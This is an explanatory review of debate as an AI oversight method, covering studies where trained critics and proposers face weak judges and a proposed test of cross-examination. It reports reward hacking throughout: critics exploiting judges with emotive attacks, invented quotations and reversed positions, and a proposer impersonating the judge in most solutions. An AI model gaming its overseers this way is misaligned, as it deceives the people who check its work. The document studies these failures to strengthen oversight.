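In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate questions about long texts. Judges answered more accurately when the debaters had been trained to win. Training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not improve accuracy. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the experiment tested whether debate helps judges, not whether it teaches a model to choose better answers.

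Newer experiments test this second effect. One model, the proposer, answers a question, and another, the critic, argues that the answer is wrong. In the July 2026 study, both were copies of Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. They debated fairly hard competition maths questions before a much weaker judge, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The critic spoke once in the shorter format, while the longer one added a reply from the proposer and a final statement from the critic.

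The proposer's answers became more accurate in every run. With the weak judge, both debate formats did better than training the proposer alone on the judge's verdicts, but worse than rewarding it directly for correct answers. The reported comparison used one random seed, and the researchers cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from it.

The judge did worse as training continued. In the longer format, it started to reject many correct solutions after about 50 steps, because the critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language. The researchers thought the proposer kept improving because it still benefited from giving the best answer it could, even if the judge would probably reject it. The same problem developed more slowly with a stronger judge. The researchers blamed the rules, which rewarded the critic only for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong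 and also gave the critic the last word.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model could already solve most of these questions, which led the team to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' own study, published in August 2026, used harder questions and didn't limit the reasoning. They trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the smaller Flash Lite as a fixed judge. When they trained the proposer alone, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training the proposer alone.

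The two-point gain is small, but keeping it matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop. Kenton and colleagues also found that, without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did so in about 90% of its solutions.

Debate didn't stop the critic from exploiting the judge. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, won almost every debate, and made the proposer's accuracy collapse. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting the critic's visible text, but not its private reasoning, to between 50 and 150 words. They think debate training probably produces this exploitation by default, and acknowledge that a word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

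A reply from the proposer improved the verdicts of a weaker judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in under fifty words. But the critic bluffed often and invented quotations from the solution. Anthropic had dealt with invented quotations by having a program check quotations against the source and telling the judge to trust only those that matched. In cross-examination, the program that runs the debate could copy the question and answer into the transcript, so a debater couldn't invent an admission.

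In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study debate. Its researchers sampled many statements and kept those the judge favoured, a method called best-of-N, instead of training the debaters. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500. The main experiments covered 28 questions involving programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles.

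On programming questions, choosing the solutions that most impressed the judge lowered accuracy, but adding a critic prevented this. Choosing the strongest critiques was not clearly better than using an ordinary one. In preliminary training runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a fixed critic did no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train the critic alongside the proposer. Arcadia's researchers note that their result could reflect a small sample or too little pressure on the proposer. But if an ordinary critic is enough, adding rules to strengthen the opponent is less urgent.

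In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tested prover-estimator debate, the format designed to deal with obfuscated arguments. They used small Llama models, mostly with 1 billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages. Stronger models checked the final subclaims. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better.

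Guan and Hou argue that this kind of training can't turn the protocol's incentives into learned behaviour, and that scale alone doesn't explain the failure. Their data support a narrower conclusion. The prover barely changed during training, so it never learned to exploit the estimator or to argue well. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Training the 8-billion-parameter model for 120 rounds took four days, which limited what they could test. Cross-examination would probably also fail with such debaters, because asking what a subclaim means doesn't help much if the subclaim is irrelevant to the argument.

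None of these experiments lets a debater question a past copy. Kenton and colleagues' training method comes closest because its copies continue from a saved point, but they don't answer questions about it.

### A contradiction the judge ignored

In the longer format of the July 2026 study, the critic learned to agree at first that the solution appeared correct, then call it incorrect in its final statement. The weak judge often sided with the critic, even though both statements were in the transcript.

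Cross-examination relies on judges to punish contradictions of this kind. The contradiction here was about whether the solution was right, which made it much easier to spot than two meanings of "displacement". A judge that overlooks it may also overlook a quotation from a past copy.

But the study doesn't show that exposing contradictions is useless, because the critic spoke last and the proposer had no chance to point out the critic's change of position. The judge also had to decide whether the solution was valid, not whether a debater had lied, and a critic can honestly change its mind after finding an error. Barnes and colleagues told their judges to treat a proven lie as decisive, but nobody has tested whether a small model would follow that instruction when the critic's language is forceful.

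Elasky and colleagues found a similar weakness without any training. Weak judges often summarised the arguments instead of checking them. In one pairing of Qwen models, the judge classified about 88% of answers correctly when the critic was right, but only 47% when the critic was wrong. Questions that the critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, so the critic's influence may not explain the whole difference. Later replies from the debaters added almost nothing to the judge's accuracy, and a quotation from a past copy would also come late in the debate.

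Judges can also react too strongly to inconsistency. Arcadia Alignment's debaters had no private reasoning, so a critic would sometimes announce several flaws, realise each was mistaken, and only then find a real one. By that point the judge was suspicious of the critic and might not believe the correct objection. Similarly, a single clumsy answer from an honest debater's copy could make the judge distrust that debater.

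A critic that can recognize the correct answer may still struggle to convince a judge of it. Kenton and colleagues trained one critic to classify solutions and another to persuade a fixed judge of the correct verdict, using the correct answers as a training signal for both. The first learned its task reasonably well, but the second improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too random or rarely changed.

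Human judges have weaknesses of their own. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one of 68 debates about who committed the crime in one of four detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to an early impression. These styles shifted verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study included only manipulations that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the effect might be smaller in a typical debate.

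Only 30% of participants correctly identified the manipulative side. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Cross-examination might therefore help, because judges may discount a trick once they recognise it. But people who notice tricks may just be more careful readers, and nobody in the study pointed the tricks out to participants.

Participants were also right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap to speaking order, but the correct side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so differences between the stories could explain some or all of it.

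A developer could use a separate model, rather than the judge, to detect contradictions. It would read only the original statement, the copy's answer and the debater's current claim, then decide whether they conflict. This would be a much smaller task than judging the debate, and emotive language elsewhere in the transcript couldn't influence the model. But the model would still have to tell a contradiction from a harmless change in wording, and debaters would have an incentive to learn to fool it.

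### Possible reasons for the gap

None of these researchers explains why they left cross-examination out, so any explanation is partly inference. The clearest change in the published record is that researchers turned to obfuscated arguments, which questioning past copies can't fix, and designed new protocols to avoid them. Still, one supporter of debate called cross-examination "a big deal" in a 2025 forum discussion.

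The models were also less capable in the first attempts at debate training. In 2023, Anthropic had each debater make a single argument because its models couldn't sustain several rounds, and a debater that speaks only once can't change its meaning later. Weaker models explain the early experiments better than those from 2026, in which the models could write replies.

The choice of tasks probably matters more now. Researchers want questions with checkable answers so they can tell whether debate has improved accuracy. They therefore use maths, programming and puzzles, where the final answer is usually a number, a program or a grid, so the proposer can't later claim to have meant something else. In Kenton and colleagues' main format, the proposer also speaks only once, so there is no later statement for a past copy to contradict.

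The judge used by Kenton and colleagues also decides only whether the final answer is correct. If the critic proves that the proposer used a word in two senses, the judge still has to work out whether the answer is right. They acknowledge that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, since spotting a flaw in an argument is often easier than solving the problem. Cross-examination is designed to expose such flaws, so this scoring rule would make it look less useful than it might be in other setups.

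Ambiguity did appear in their debates, but mostly in the questions. The critic learned to quibble about the wording, for example by asking whether a problem was about real or complex numbers. Questioning the proposer can't settle what the question's author meant. Kenton and colleagues want to extend debate to tasks such as summarising long documents, open-ended research and value judgements. A debater's own terms are more likely to be ambiguous in these tasks, so cross-examination would be more useful.

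Simpler protocols also have unsolved problems. Kenton and colleagues had to limit their critic to 150 words to keep training stable, even after cutting the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, so they had good reason not to let the critic ask questions as well. They also warn that two roles sharing the same weights may interfere with each other's learning. Past copies would add a third role, and the resulting game may have no equilibrium. Rohin Shah and the other researchers on that study wanted a good first answer above all, since they discard the rest of the debate after training. They were therefore willing to accept a critic that sometimes lied, provided the proposer's answers improved.

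Finally, nobody has measured how much cross-examination helps. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it "also seems to help in practice", but gave no win rates. A developer can estimate the resources it requires fairly easily, as the figures above show, but has no measured benefit to weigh against them. The choice of tasks and the instability of simpler debates seem the strongest of these explanations, because both apply directly to the experiments of 2026. They also reinforce each other. While researchers are still fixing the basic game, they need questions whose answers they can check, and they have little reason to add cross-examination for such questions.

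### An experiment to measure the benefit

A fair test would need questions that have known answers but whose arguments depend on ambiguous terms. Physics puzzles like the iceberg problem would work, but they would have to be new, since a model may have memorised published ones. Each debate would need at least three rounds, so that a debater could make a claim, have it attacked and then reinterpret it.

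The first step wouldn't need a judge. Researchers would use best-of-N to select dishonest arguments that win, then pick an ambiguous phrase from round 1. They would ask the same question about that phrase to copies of the debater that had read only round 1 and to copies that had read the entire debate. If the two groups gave the same mix of answers, the debater wouldn't be adapting its meaning, so cross-examination would have nothing to expose. A clear difference would show how often debaters change their meaning.

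The next step would compare three versions of debate.

| Version | Who answers questions | What they have read |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | Nobody | Not applicable |
| Live questions | The current opponent | The whole debate |
| Cross-examination | A past copy of the opponent | The debate up to the statement in question |

Every version should use the same models, the same total amount of generated text and the same limit on what the judge reads. Debaters who can't ask questions would get extra reasoning instead. Arcadia Alignment used a similar control and found that extra reasoning helped more than debate on formal proofs. Live questions and cross-examination would differ only in what the answerer had read, so comparing them would show whether it helps to hide the later rounds from the answerer.

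The dishonest debater should have a chance to adapt to each version, because cross-examination would look too effective against an opponent unfamiliar with the rules. Researchers should also record how often honest debaters lose because of a single misleading answer from a copy. If a judge is right 70% of the time without cross-examination, detecting a rise to 80% would take about 290 debates per version by the usual statistical standards, and a rise to 75% would take about 1,250. The debates would need to cover many questions, since repeated debates about the same iceberg provide much less independent evidence.

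Researchers could test the judge separately by inserting quotations into otherwise identical transcripts. Some quotations would contradict the debater's current position, while others would restate it in different words. A useful judge would penalise only the contradictions, even when the debater used forceful language. If debaters often changed their meaning but judges ignored the evidence, researchers would need to improve the judge before expecting past copies to help.

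If cross-examination passed these tests, the last step would be to train a proposer under each version and compare the accuracy of their opening answers. Training would have to continue well past the first peak in accuracy, because Kenton and colleagues' proposer improved at first even without a critic, then became less accurate.
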